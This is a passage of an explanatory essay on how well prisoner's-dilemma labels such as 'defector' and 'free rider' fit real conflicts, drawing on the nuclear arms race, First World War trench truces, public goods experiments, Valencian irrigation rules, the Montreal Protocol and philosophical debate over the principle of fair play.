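In the comments, a reader objected that Arnold had changed the mathematics when the only problem was the word "defect". The reader argued that the mathematics of the prisoner's dilemma doesn't make defection antisocial or cooperation good, so someone who dislikes the connotations should rename the move and keep the game. Another reader replied that the game was wrong too, because the people who stayed out of a plan weren't gaining at the planner's expense. Switching to the stag hunt corrects a mistake about those people's preferences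 if they would have joined once others did, but it only softens the accusation if they would have stayed out and enjoyed the results.

### What the superpowers wanted

For decades the nuclear arms race was a standard political example of the prisoner's dilemma. On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union were each better off arming whatever the other did, though both would have preferred mutual disarmament to an arms race. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, checked this against survey data from the US Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and against both countries' public declarations. Plous concluded that the arms race might better fit a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side most prefers mutual disarmament but believes the other most prefers to be the only one armed.

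Each side then has the preferences of a stag hunt but thinks its opponent has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the other to arm regardless, so its best response is to arm too. When both do, each takes the other's missiles as proof that it was right. Both sides would also arm in a prisoner's dilemma, so someone counting missiles could not tell the two situations apart.

The remedies differ, however. In an experiment by Plous (1987), people played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against different strategies. Keeping to the status quo led to continued competition in both games, but disarmament initiatives brought significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense because a player who wants to disarm but distrusts the other side learns from a first step that the other side may be willing to disarm too, whereas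 a player who wants to be the only one armed sees a chance to gain that advantage.

The surveys are weaker evidence than the experiment because politicians have good reasons to tell a researcher they favour disarmament. Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners had less at stake. They more often saw the superpowers in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual dilemma, but they were guessing at other countries' preferences.

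Declassified documents can help show what a government preferred. By May 1955 American and Soviet negotiators were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) uses declassified American documents to argue that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. The game was therefore deadlock. If the Soviet negotiators had thought it was a prisoner's dilemma, they might have offered stricter inspections or threatened to retaliate against cheating, but neither would have persuaded a government that preferred no treaty.

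So a government's public support for an agreement is poor evidence that the answer to the third question is yes. Internal papers are better evidence when they exist. When they don't, an analyst can look at what the government does when the other side accepts its terms.

### Asking people to rank the outcomes

In one study in *Mental Models at Work*, Halevy, Cohen and colleagues (2014) tried to find out which games people believe they are in. They asked 413 adults which outcomes would be best and worst for them in a conflict with someone else. For the best outcome, 84 per cent chose mutual cooperation over competing while the other side cooperated. For the worst, 53 per cent chose cooperating while the other side competed, and 47 per cent chose both sides competing.

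A player in a prisoner's dilemma does best by exploiting the other, so at most 16 per cent of these people had that game in mind. Some of that 16 per cent will have been thinking of chicken, in which exploiting the other is also best but a clash is worst. If someone ranks exploiting first and being exploited last, we know that T is at the top and S at the bottom, but not whether R is above P. That person could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock, and we could tell which only from the answer to the third question.

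These beliefs can also change. In an interview with Krakovsky (2013), Halevy said that people who most wanted to exploit others experienced the most hostility at work over twelve weeks. The hostility people experienced predicted their beliefs at the end of the study, even after controlling for their initial beliefs. Treating colleagues as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore help create one.

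The answers also depend on how the researcher asks. For *Constructing Conflict Templates*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Steinmann (2026) asked 268 people to invent a conflict between two people and evaluate its four outcomes. Their evaluations formed a stag hunt in 32.5 per cent of cases, chicken in 9 per cent and a prisoner's dilemma in only 3.7 per cent (ten people). Of the 172 participants who filled in a table of payoffs, nine produced a prisoner's dilemma, compared with one of the 96 who described the outcomes in words and ranked them. The payoff tables also led to more competitive games in general.

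Moreover, 38 of those 96 people used exactly the same phrase for the two outcomes in which one side cooperates and the other doesn't. These are the outcomes that give a player T and S, so nobody could work out from such a ranking whether the person preferred exploiting to being exploited. An interviewer should spell out who does what in each outcome before asking anyone to rank them. (The participants were mostly young, and they made up their own conflicts, so the percentages can't tell us how common each game is in politics.)

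In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported an experiment in which people played the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. They cooperated more when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Someone who cares only about the stakes should defect under either name, because defecting pays more whatever the others do. So at least some of the players must have cared about something else, such as doing what the others would do or what seemed appropriate. Asking an official "Would you defect from the treaty?" also labels the situation and could affect the answer, so it is safer to ask "Would you meet your target if the others met theirs?"

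### Truces in the trenches

People's preferences are even harder to find out after the event. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain the "live-and-let-live" system of the First World War, in which opposing soldiers on the Western Front kept up unofficial truces despite their commanders. Some held fire at mealtimes, for example, or left certain areas alone.

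Northcott and Alexandrova, in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, grant that parts of Axelrod's story fit. Soldiers answered a breach with limited retaliation. They shot expertly at a harmless barn to show that they could hurt the enemy, and experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules. Axelrod's most striking evidence is how the truces ended. Headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches, which a battalion could not fake because it had to produce prisoners or casualties. The raids led to real retaliation, and the truces collapsed.

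But much of the story doesn't fit. Retaliation was typically about three times as strong as the original breach, whereas tit for tat would have matched it. Breaches were also common, but there would have been none if both sides had followed tit for tat from a peaceful start. Tony Ashworth, the historian whose work Axelrod relied on, estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. He found them mainly between non-elite units, and explained this by the different attitudes and incentives of elite troops. The repeated game alone doesn't explain why only some stretches of the front were quiet.

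The soldiers' payoffs may not have formed a prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod argued only briefly that they did, and Northcott and Alexandrova cite the political scientist Joanne Gowa and the statistician Andrew Gelman as critics of that argument. An ordinary soldier would quite possibly have held fire if the men opposite did, since shooting invited a reply and killing one sentry would hardly shorten the war. That preference points to a stag hunt or to harmony. The generals, who tried hard to stop the truces, presumably preferred fighting on both sides to peace on both sides, and so would have answered no to the third question.

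Axelrod defended his model by arguing that simple models are useful because reality is so complicated, and that they can guide thought without matching every detail. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the soldiers did not need this guide because they already understood reciprocity. One soldier wrote a story in which the Germans hand over a fresh corpse so that the British can report a raid they never made. Worse, they argue, the model drew attention away from important matters such as how truces began, how soldiers coped with breaches, and how keeping a truce came to feel like a moral duty.

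This is a strong case against the claim that the model explains the truces, but a weaker one against using the model to generate questions. Asking privates, gunners and generals separately how they ranked the outcomes would have led towards the differences that Ashworth found, though Ashworth found them without game theory. Northcott and Alexandrova themselves accept that the model has been a useful guide in some cases, such as research on entrepreneurs and their investors.

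### Sides without a single ranking

People in the same conflict can be playing different games. Bruns describes a game in which one player has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and the other has those of chicken. The first player will defect whatever the second does, so the second must choose between giving in and disaster, and gives in. Averaging the two players' payoffs would hide why the result is lopsided. *Games Groups Play* (Halevy, Chou and Murnighan, 2011) suggests that the parties to a conflict between groups may describe it as different games.

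Members of one side can disagree too. Infantrymen in the trenches could rarely hit the enemy's gunners, so they persuaded their own gunners to answer a bombardment by shelling the enemy's infantry, who would then press their own gunners to stop. Halevy, Sagiv and colleagues found in *Perceiving intergroup conflict* (2006) that whether people saw the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as chicken, a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma was related to their party, their vote and how strongly they identified with their nation. Halevy told Krakovsky that a leader whose supporters are split in this way will struggle to find a strategy they all accept. Evangelista similarly criticizes tit for tat for treating each state as a single actor and so ignoring domestic pressure to arm.

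Voting doesn't necessarily turn these views into a single ranking. Suppose a parliament has three factions of equal size, and they rank the possible results of a treaty like this, from best to worst:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faction A** | Only we break it | All comply | None complies | Only we comply |
| **Faction B** | All comply | None complies | Only we break it | Only we comply |
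| **Faction C** | None complies | Only we break it | All comply | Only we comply |

If the others comply, factions A and C outvote B to break the treaty. If the others don't comply, all three factions vote to break it. A and B outvote C in preferring that everyone complies rather than no one. The parliament's majority preferences are therefore those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

But only faction A has those preferences. B is in a stag hunt and C is in deadlock. The majority's preferences also form a cycle. A majority would rather break the treaty alone than have everyone comply, and would rather have everyone comply than no one. But B and C, who also make up a majority, would rather have no one comply than break the treaty alone. No single player could rank the outcomes that way. If other countries imposed sanctions designed for a defector, they would be treating the whole parliament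 as if it were faction A, when B wants to know that others will comply and C wants a different treaty or none.

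## Where the labels fit and what they help to predict

Sanctions designed for a defector would suit that parliament if all three factions ranked the outcomes as faction A does. Many groups do share a ranking. Four flatmates who share a kitchen probably all want it clean, and may have agreed on a washing-up rota. Each would still rather skip their own night, and the others can see by morning whether they did. "Defected" fairly describes a flatmate who leaves the pans in the sink on their night.

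The kitchen meets four conditions:

1. Every member would rather have everyone contribute than no one.
2. The members agree on what each of them should contribute.
3. Each member does better by contributing less than that, whatever the others do.
4. The others can tell who has contributed and who hasn't.

The first and third conditions make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The second fixes the baseline, so nobody can dispute which acts count as defecting. A dilemma can exist without the fourth, but then the group can't label the right person as a defector or do much about the shirking.

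When all four hold, the case for the labels is strong. A defector also wants the shared good and has accepted the rule, so calling them a defector doesn't impose anyone else's values on them, and members can sensibly vote for a fine they may one day have to pay. Researchers can also test the model's predictions that contributions should shrink when nothing stops people from shirking and recover when something does.

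### Letting members punish one another

Experiments support the first prediction. Fehr and Gächter summarise Fehr and Schmidt's survey of twelve public goods experiments without punishment. Average contributions started at 40 to 60 per cent of what players had, but in the last round 73 per cent of the 1,042 players gave nothing.

To test the second prediction, Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in groups of four with 20 tokens each. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign punishment points to one another. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Assigning points cost the punisher between 1 token for one point and 30 tokens for ten.

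Contributions rose sharply once players could pay to punish others. If all the players cared only about their own money, this option would have changed nothing. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, so nobody would fear punishment there, and the same reasoning applies to each round before it.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Same group throughout, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
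| **Same group throughout, last round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| **New group each round, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **New group each round, last round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In one group, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. In the groups that stayed together, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to wipe out about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Players who gave more than the average received far fewer. So the label "defector" mostly predicted whom people would punish, while the usual assumption that players are selfish wrongly predicted that nobody would punish.

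Punishment can raise contributions without leaving a group better off, because both the punisher and the punished player lose money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested this with 7,100 participants and 360 versions of the game. They varied 14 features at once, including the size of the group (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' money in the first wave and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second.

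But punishment lowered average earnings. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect varied greatly between versions. In the second wave, which repeated each version 8 to 12 times, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of how well punishment worked. A group that correctly identifies its defectors may therefore still earn less if it punishes them.

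Some players also punish generous contributors. In *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants. In some places people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, sometimes enough to cancel out the cooperation gained through punishment. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly began to benefit from investing together, while in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens a substantial proportion paid to penalise people more generous than themselves.

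Herrmann and colleagues found more of this behaviour where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak, and concluded that punishment benefits a group only when strong norms support it. That fits the second condition. An experimenter can give students in Minsk and Boston the same payoffs but not a shared idea of what each person ought to contribute. Without one, a generous player may look like someone trying to raise the standard for everybody else.

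The structure of the game also matters. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment did the expected damage in the standard game. But when the lowest contribution determined the whole group's result, participants punished less, contributed substantially more than they did without punishment, and ended up better off.

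### How much the future has to matter

Players who meet repeatedly don't need fines to punish a defector, because they can stop cooperating. In the harshest version, permanent retaliation, each of two players cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever.

Let w be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if the player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. For example, a government that values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, and sees an 80 per cent chance of still being in the game, has a w of 0.72. The two options are then worth

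cooperating for ever: R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

defecting now: T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w)

Cooperation holds if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − w gives R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. When w is 1/2, the later losses add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the defector breaks even.

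Above the threshold, cooperation can last, but it may not start. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, both will defect however much they care about the future. The choice between starting with cooperation and always defecting has become a stag hunt, so the players need to expect each other to cooperate as well as care about the future.

The threshold stays low in larger groups. It is (68 − 60)/(68 − 20), or 1/6, in the public goods game with five members, and about 0.32 if fifty people share a project that still returns 3 tokens in total for each token contributed. The bigger problem for large groups is that a single lapse by anyone ends cooperation for everyone. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally missing a contribution in each round, the chance of getting through ten rounds without a lapse is 61 per cent for five people and less than 1 per cent for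 fifty. Cooperation survives accidents better when retaliation is milder, but milder retaliation is also less of a deterrent.

Poor monitoring raises the threshold. If monitoring detects only a fraction q of defections, the threshold becomes (T − R)/((T − R) + q(R − P)). For the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, this is 1/(1 + q). It rises from 1/2 when monitoring detects every defection to 2/3 when it detects half of them, and to 10/11 when it detects only one in ten.

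Permanent retaliation also hurts the people who carry it out. After a defection, everyone would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a player who foresees this is less deterred from defecting. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) applies this point to treaties. It argues that the optimistic results about repeated play assume that the parties can't renegotiate, whereas governments do so constantly. When three or more parties can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible to sustain. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then takes penalties so severe that nobody would impose them.

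### Sharing water in Valencia

People who share a resource can do a lot to make defection visible and its punishment bearable. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes several examples, and one of the oldest is the irrigated farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain, where rain is scarce and the river is unreliable. Eighty-four farmers who used two of the canals met in a monastery on 29 May 1435 to approve written rules. These covered who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, who maintained the canals, how to elect officials and what fines to charge.

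In ordinary dry conditions, farmers along a channel take turns drawing water, starting at its head. When the water arrives, a farmer opens the gate and takes as much as the crops need, with no time limit, but must not waste any. A farmer who isn't ready must wait for the next rotation. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water get it first.

Farmers are tempted to take water out of turn, since it may run past their drying fields days before their turn comes. But the next farmer in line is usually waiting near the canal for the gate ahead to close. The farmers also pay "ditch-riders" to patrol, supervised by an elected official called a syndic, who must farm land on the same canal. Disputes go to a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside Valencia cathedral. Its members hear the parties without lawyers and decide on the spot, and the syndic of the canal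 in question takes no part in the decision.

Books of fines survive from Castellón, which had a very similar system. They list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, and some 200 thefts were recorded out of those 25,000 chances, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true number was four times the recorded one, the rate would be only about 3 per cent.

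The rules allowed heavy fines, but farmers usually paid a few pennies, depending on the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what they could afford. These fines were much milder than permanent retaliation, which would have ruined the system within weeks, since about a third of the farmers had some encounter with a guard each year. Ostrom describes a steeper scale of penalties in traditional Japanese villages that shared mountain land. A patrolman might settle a first offence for some cash and sake. More serious offenders lost their harvest and had to pay to get their tools and horses back, and the worst faced ostracism or banishment.

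The farmers of Valencia agreed on the good long before they wrote down their rules in 1435. All of them needed water, and custom had already settled much of how to share it. The right to it belonged to land that had been irrigated before the Christian conquest of 1238, in proportion to its area. Owners of land classed as dry had no such right, so the agreement covered only the people inside the system. (Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, calls for an update of Ostrom's account and of the earlier studies behind it.)

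People who agree about the good may still disagree about the rule. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a patrolman came upon thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They broke the rule because they needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. The village fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school. It seems to have treated them more like people who disagreed with the rule than like thieves.

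### The Montreal Protocol

Treaties are a harder test, because no court can force a government to join one or stay in it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Twenty-four countries took part at the start, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

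A country outside the Montreal Protocol could benefit from the ozone layer that others were paying to protect. It could also attract the factories that the treaty was closing elsewhere, which economists call "leakage". The treaty therefore banned members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, and products that used them, with non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined.

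A trade ban usually hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that it will last. Barrett argues that leakage made this one believable. Without the ban, production would have moved abroad and undone the members' own cuts, so they had a selfish reason to keep it. The threat of trade restrictions also worked on members. When Russia threatened not to comply, a hint of restrictions from the others was enough to dissuade it.

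The ban also changed the game. Suppose that joining costs a country 10 more than it gains from its own cuts, and that an outsider loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. The country does better by staying out if the treaty has fewer than ten members, and by joining if it has more than ten. Joining is now a stag hunt, although cutting CFCs is still a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, say that linking trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game of this general kind.

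Barrett thinks such threats are fair only against free riders. Some countries may damage the environment but have no interest in protecting it, and sanctions would force them to pay for something they don't want. The protocol dealt with this by having rich countries cover poor countries' costs of complying. That made joining attractive, but it also created a new temptation for rich countries to withhold the payments, so they had to be held to them.

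It is hard to tell how much the trade measures contributed to the protocol's success, because governments already agreed on many of the issues. The theory that CFCs destroy ozone appeared in 1974, according to the OECD. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosols in 1978, and British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists agreed on the cause, industry had reasonable substitutes, and the expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, quotes President Reagan praising the Senate's unanimous approval of the protocol.

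For some influential countries, the expected benefits justified even acting alone. They would answer yes to all three questions about compliance, so they were in harmony rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The trade measures mattered for countries that wanted the ozone layer protected but would have preferred to leave the cost to others, and the payments for those that the cost would otherwise have kept out. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on equity, flexibility and accountability than on deterrence. Since the treaty combined all of these, we can't tell from its success how well trade sanctions would have worked without the payments or the prior agreement.

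A treaty can have many members and still fail. Barrett points out that every country can join a treaty and comply with it while they all free ride, because they have set the targets too low. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Ostrom's warning

The farmers of Valencia wrote their own rules and paid their own guards. In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom argues that people who reason from the prisoner's dilemma tend to overlook this possibility. The prisoners can't change the prosecutor's terms because they are in jail, but farmers and fishers can often change the rules they work under. Ostrom calls the model dangerous when people use it as a metaphor to guide policy. They notice that a real situation resembles the model in one or two ways, assume that it matches in the others, and conclude that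 only an outside authority can help.

Ostrom uses two herders who share a meadow to show what can go wrong. If both limit their herds, each makes a profit of 10, and if both overgraze, each makes nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder makes 11 and the other loses 1. An authority that fines every overgrazer 2 solves the problem, because overgrazing alone then brings 9 instead of 11.

But suppose the authority judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time. A herder who keeps to the limit then pays 0.6 in fines on average, and one who overgrazes pays 1.4. If the other herder keeps to the limit, a herder gets 9.6 on average by overgrazing and 9.4 by keeping to the limit. Overgrazing is also the better choice if the other herder overgrazes, so both overgraze. Each then loses 1.4 on average, whereas without the authority they would have broken even. The fines prevent overgrazing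 only if the authority is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

Experiments also suggest that unreliable punishment does harm, though for a different reason. According to *The cost of noise*, when chance affected the outcome of punishments in online public goods games, players punished more, but more of the punishment was antisocial and cooperation did not increase.

The metaphor has also done damage outside the laboratory. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had long managed. Advocates argued that villagers couldn't look after forests, but in many places villagers had for generations limited how much they cut. In some of these countries the state then hired too few foresters to enforce its rules and paid them so little that many took bribes. Forests that had been closed to outsiders became open to anyone. The policy treated the villagers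 as defectors in an unsolved dilemma, when their rules had already solved it, and removing those rules helped to recreate it.

Outsiders may also lack the knowledge to write good rules. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey were fighting over the best spots. Through about ten years of trial and error, they developed a list of sites far enough apart that no boat's nets blocked fish from reaching another's. Each September they draw lots for a starting site. They then move one site east every day until January and one site west every day until May, so everyone gets a turn at the good spots. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the fisher assigned to it that day, and other fishers have confronted the few offenders in the local coffeehouse. Ostrom doubts that officials could have mapped those sites without spending a long time fishing there.

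Ostrom still called the models extremely useful for explaining how rational people can, in some circumstances, produce a result that none of them wants, and she used small games like the herders' to think through possible remedies. She also accepted that some groups stay trapped. Their members may be unable to talk to each other or have no reason to trust each other, or powerful people who profit from the current situation may block change. Such groups may need outside help, and Ostrom wanted researchers to find out what distinguishes them from groups like the fishers of Alanya.

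## Telling free riders from people who do not want the good

The fishers of Alanya fought over the best spots, but all of them wanted to catch fish. In other disputes, people who refuse to pay say they never wanted what the others are paying for. Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, objected to paying fees to a union he had not joined. The law required the union to bargain for him as well as its members, and Emory Law (2018) reports that many people thought the fees fair for that reason. Without the fees, workers could get the benefits of bargaining for free.

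Janus rejected the label "free rider". The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules mandatory union dues violate free speech rights* quotes Justice Samuel Alito's summary of Janus's claim that he was more like "a person shanghaied for an unwanted voyage". The US Supreme Court ruled for Janus in 2018 without deciding whether that was true. Alito wrote that avoiding free riders was not a compelling interest, whichever description fitted most employees who preferred not to pay.

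People who don't contribute to a good may be free riders who want it, or they may not want it and have it forced on them. The third check is therefore to ask who would gain if everyone complied.

### Four kinds of member

In the examples so far, nearly every public good has had the same marginal return for everyone it reached. If member i has a return of a_i, the formula becomes

payoff of member i = y − g_i + a_i × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n)

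Member i gains from contributing a token only if a_i, the member's own return on each token contributed, is above 1. Member i gains from full contribution by all n members only if n × a_i is above 1, meaning a_i is above 1/n. If a_i is below 0, every token anyone contributes harms member i. These three thresholds (1, 1/n and 0) divide members into four classes.

- **Above 1.** The member pays whatever the others do. Heckathorn (1996) describes how the incentive to defect disappears once the good is valuable enough, or contributing cheap enough. Mancur Olson called a group in this position "privileged".
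- **Between 1/n and 1.** The member would rather have everyone pay than no one, but does better still by keeping the tokens. Only this class faces the prisoner's dilemma, and only its members can be free riders.
- **Between 0 and 1/n.** The member likes the good but would rather go without it than pay the share asked. This is a *holdout*.
- **Below 0.** The supposed good is a harm to this member, who is an *opponent*.

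Suppose five members have 20 tokens each and returns of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3. Since 1/n is 0.2, the first three face the dilemma, the fourth is a holdout and the fifth is an opponent.

| | Return | None pays | First three pay | All pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First, second and third members (each)** | 0.6 | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| **Fourth member** | 0.1 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
| **Fifth member** | −0.3 | 20 | 2 | −30 |
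| **Total** | | 100 | 136 | 160 |

The last two members would both answer no to all three questions about compliance, which puts them both in deadlock. To tell them apart, we also have to ask, "If you didn't have to pay, would you want the others to go ahead?" The fourth member would say yes, because 26 is better than 20, and the fifth would say no.

A holdout can also stop being one when the group grows, because each member benefits from more people's contributions. With eleven members instead of five, 1/n falls to about 0.09, so a return of 0.1 is enough to make the full deal worthwhile. A larger group would still not win over the fifth member, who loses more with every extra contributor.

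Under Robyn Dawes's *Social dilemmas*, a group is in a social dilemma only if every member does worse when all defect than when all cooperate, so the five members are not in one. The first three are in one among themselves, since each gets 36 tokens if all three pay but could get 44 by letting only the other two pay. They may resent the fourth member's free 6 tokens, but they can't easily retaliate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, a subgroup that benefits from its own contributions also harms itself if it stops contributing to punish the non-payers.

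### Gains for the group and losses for some members

If all five members pay, the total rises from 100 to 160, but the fourth member loses 10 and the fifth loses 50. So full payment is not a Pareto improvement over no payment, but it is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the first three members gain 120 between them, twice what the other two lose.

The first three could turn it into a Pareto improvement by compensating the other two. If each of them hands over 20 tokens, they can give 10 to the fourth member and 50 to the fifth, which leaves the three with 40 each and brings the other two back to 20. If they hand over 28 each instead, all five can end up with 32. Until somebody makes these payments, it is false that everyone would be better off, even though the group's total is higher.

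Once the tokens are in the pot, the first three members are better off withholding the compensation. Rich countries were in the same position after promising to pay for poor countries' compliance with the Montreal Protocol. The losers also have a reason to exaggerate their losses. If the fifth member claims a return of −0.5, the apparent loss is 70 instead of 50, and the first three would still gain by covering it.

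A more modest deal needs less trust. If only the first three pay for the good and each also gives the fifth member 6 tokens, the five members end up with 30, 30, 30, 26 and 20 tokens. Nobody loses or has to pay for something they don't want. But the total is 136 instead of 160, so a group that insists on this kind of deal gives up 24 tokens.

If the baseline is that everyone pays, and everyone's gains and losses count equally, both refusals meet Turner's two conditions for defection. The fourth member gains 18 by keeping the tokens and the fifth gains 26, while each refusal lowers the group's total by 12. This verdict is odd because both members would have been better off if the arrangement had never existed. Anyone who calls the fifth member a defector has to defend the baseline itself. Appealing to the group's total isn't enough if the fifth member's losses deserve extra weight, because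 full payment is worse than none once those losses count for more than 2.2 times as much as anyone else's gains and losses.

*Public goods and government action* (Anomaly, 2015) argues that a good that reaches many people will usually harm some of them. A park pleases its users and the neighbours who like looking at trees, but it is a nuisance to people with pollen allergies. Anomaly says government provision of public goods can therefore start to look more like redistribution than mutual benefit. Redistribution may well be justified, but the case for it differs from the case for making people keep a bargain that benefits them all.

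### A deal that would win a vote

When all the members do gain, the group has a good way of showing it. Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, proved that the outcome in which all members pay and all benefit would beat every other "realizable" outcome in a vote. (This is the political scientist Russell Hardin, not Garrett Hardin of the ruined pasture.)

In the original example, where all five members have a return of 0.6, a member who alone keeps the tokens gets 68 instead of 60, but the other four drop to 48 and will vote for full payment. If two members keep their tokens, even those two get only 56 each, so all five will vote for full payment.

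The theorem needs a restriction on the alternatives. With a return of 0.3, full payment gives each member 30. Three members could vote to make the other two pay and get 32 each, but the two payers would be left with 12, when they could have had 20 by refusing. If we exclude arrangements that give any payer less than 20, the people who gain by not paying are always a minority, because they do better than under full payment only if there are fewer than 1/a of them, and the payers get at least 20 only if there are at least 1/a payers.

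People in a true dilemma can consent to rules that bind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a vote on whether everyone pays or no one does leaves no room for free riding. Such a vote turns the dilemma into simple coordination, as long as everyone agrees that the group should provide the good.

In the unequal group, full payment still beats no payment, but by three votes to two, with the holdout and the opponent in the minority. The vote shows only that a majority gains. If the returns were 0.3 for three members and −0.3 for two, the same majority would vote for full payment because it would raise their own payoffs from 20 to 30, although the group's total would fall from 100 to 30.

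### What the fourth member owes

If only the first three pay, the fourth member still gets 6 tokens' worth of benefit. The broadest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the fourth member as a free rider, because it includes anyone who benefits without contributing. A narrower definition excludes the fourth member, because it covers only people who would pay for the good rather than go without it. The choice of definition matters because calling someone a free rider is an accusation, and philosophers have argued for decades about who deserves it.

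Their debate is about the *principle of fair play*. Simmons's *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979) traces it to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued in 1955 that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. In 1964 John Rawls added that the scheme must be just and mutually beneficial, and that the duty falls on people who have *accepted* its benefits. Full payment by the five members isn't mutually beneficial, so it would fail Rawls's test.

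Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a story about a neighbourhood. The 364 other adults run a public address system, and each spends one day a year playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. Your preferences are the same as the fourth member's. You sometimes open your window and enjoy listening, but you would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day for a year of them. Nozick thinks you have no duty to take your turn.

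Simmons replies that a fair share need not be an equal one. Someone who gets little from the broadcasts might owe an hour, while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half. In the five-member example, suppose the first four members raise 60 tokens in proportion to their returns. The fourth member contributes about 3 and ends up with nearly 23, and the first three end up with about 37 each. All four are better off than they would be without the good. A fourth member who refuses this deal, hoping that the others will fund the good anyway, is an ordinary free rider. So whether someone is a holdout depends on the share they are asked to contribute, and a group that asks for equal shares may create holdouts that another rule would not.

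Simmons mainly replies that receiving a benefit differs from accepting it. A mad doctor who kidnaps you and injects you with a drag that makes you cleverer and stronger has benefited you, but you haven't accepted the benefit. To accept a benefit, you must either have tried to get it or have taken it willingly and knowingly, which includes thinking it worth what you must give in return.

To show what acceptance looks like, Simmons imagines that the neighbourhood digs a well. Jones votes against it and refuses to pay, then sneaks out every night to fetch water. Simmons calls him a perfect example of a free rider. Jones's trips show that he wants the water, but not that he would rather pay a full share than go without, so his preferences might still be those of a holdout. That makes no difference to Simmons, because Jones went out of his way to take the benefit.

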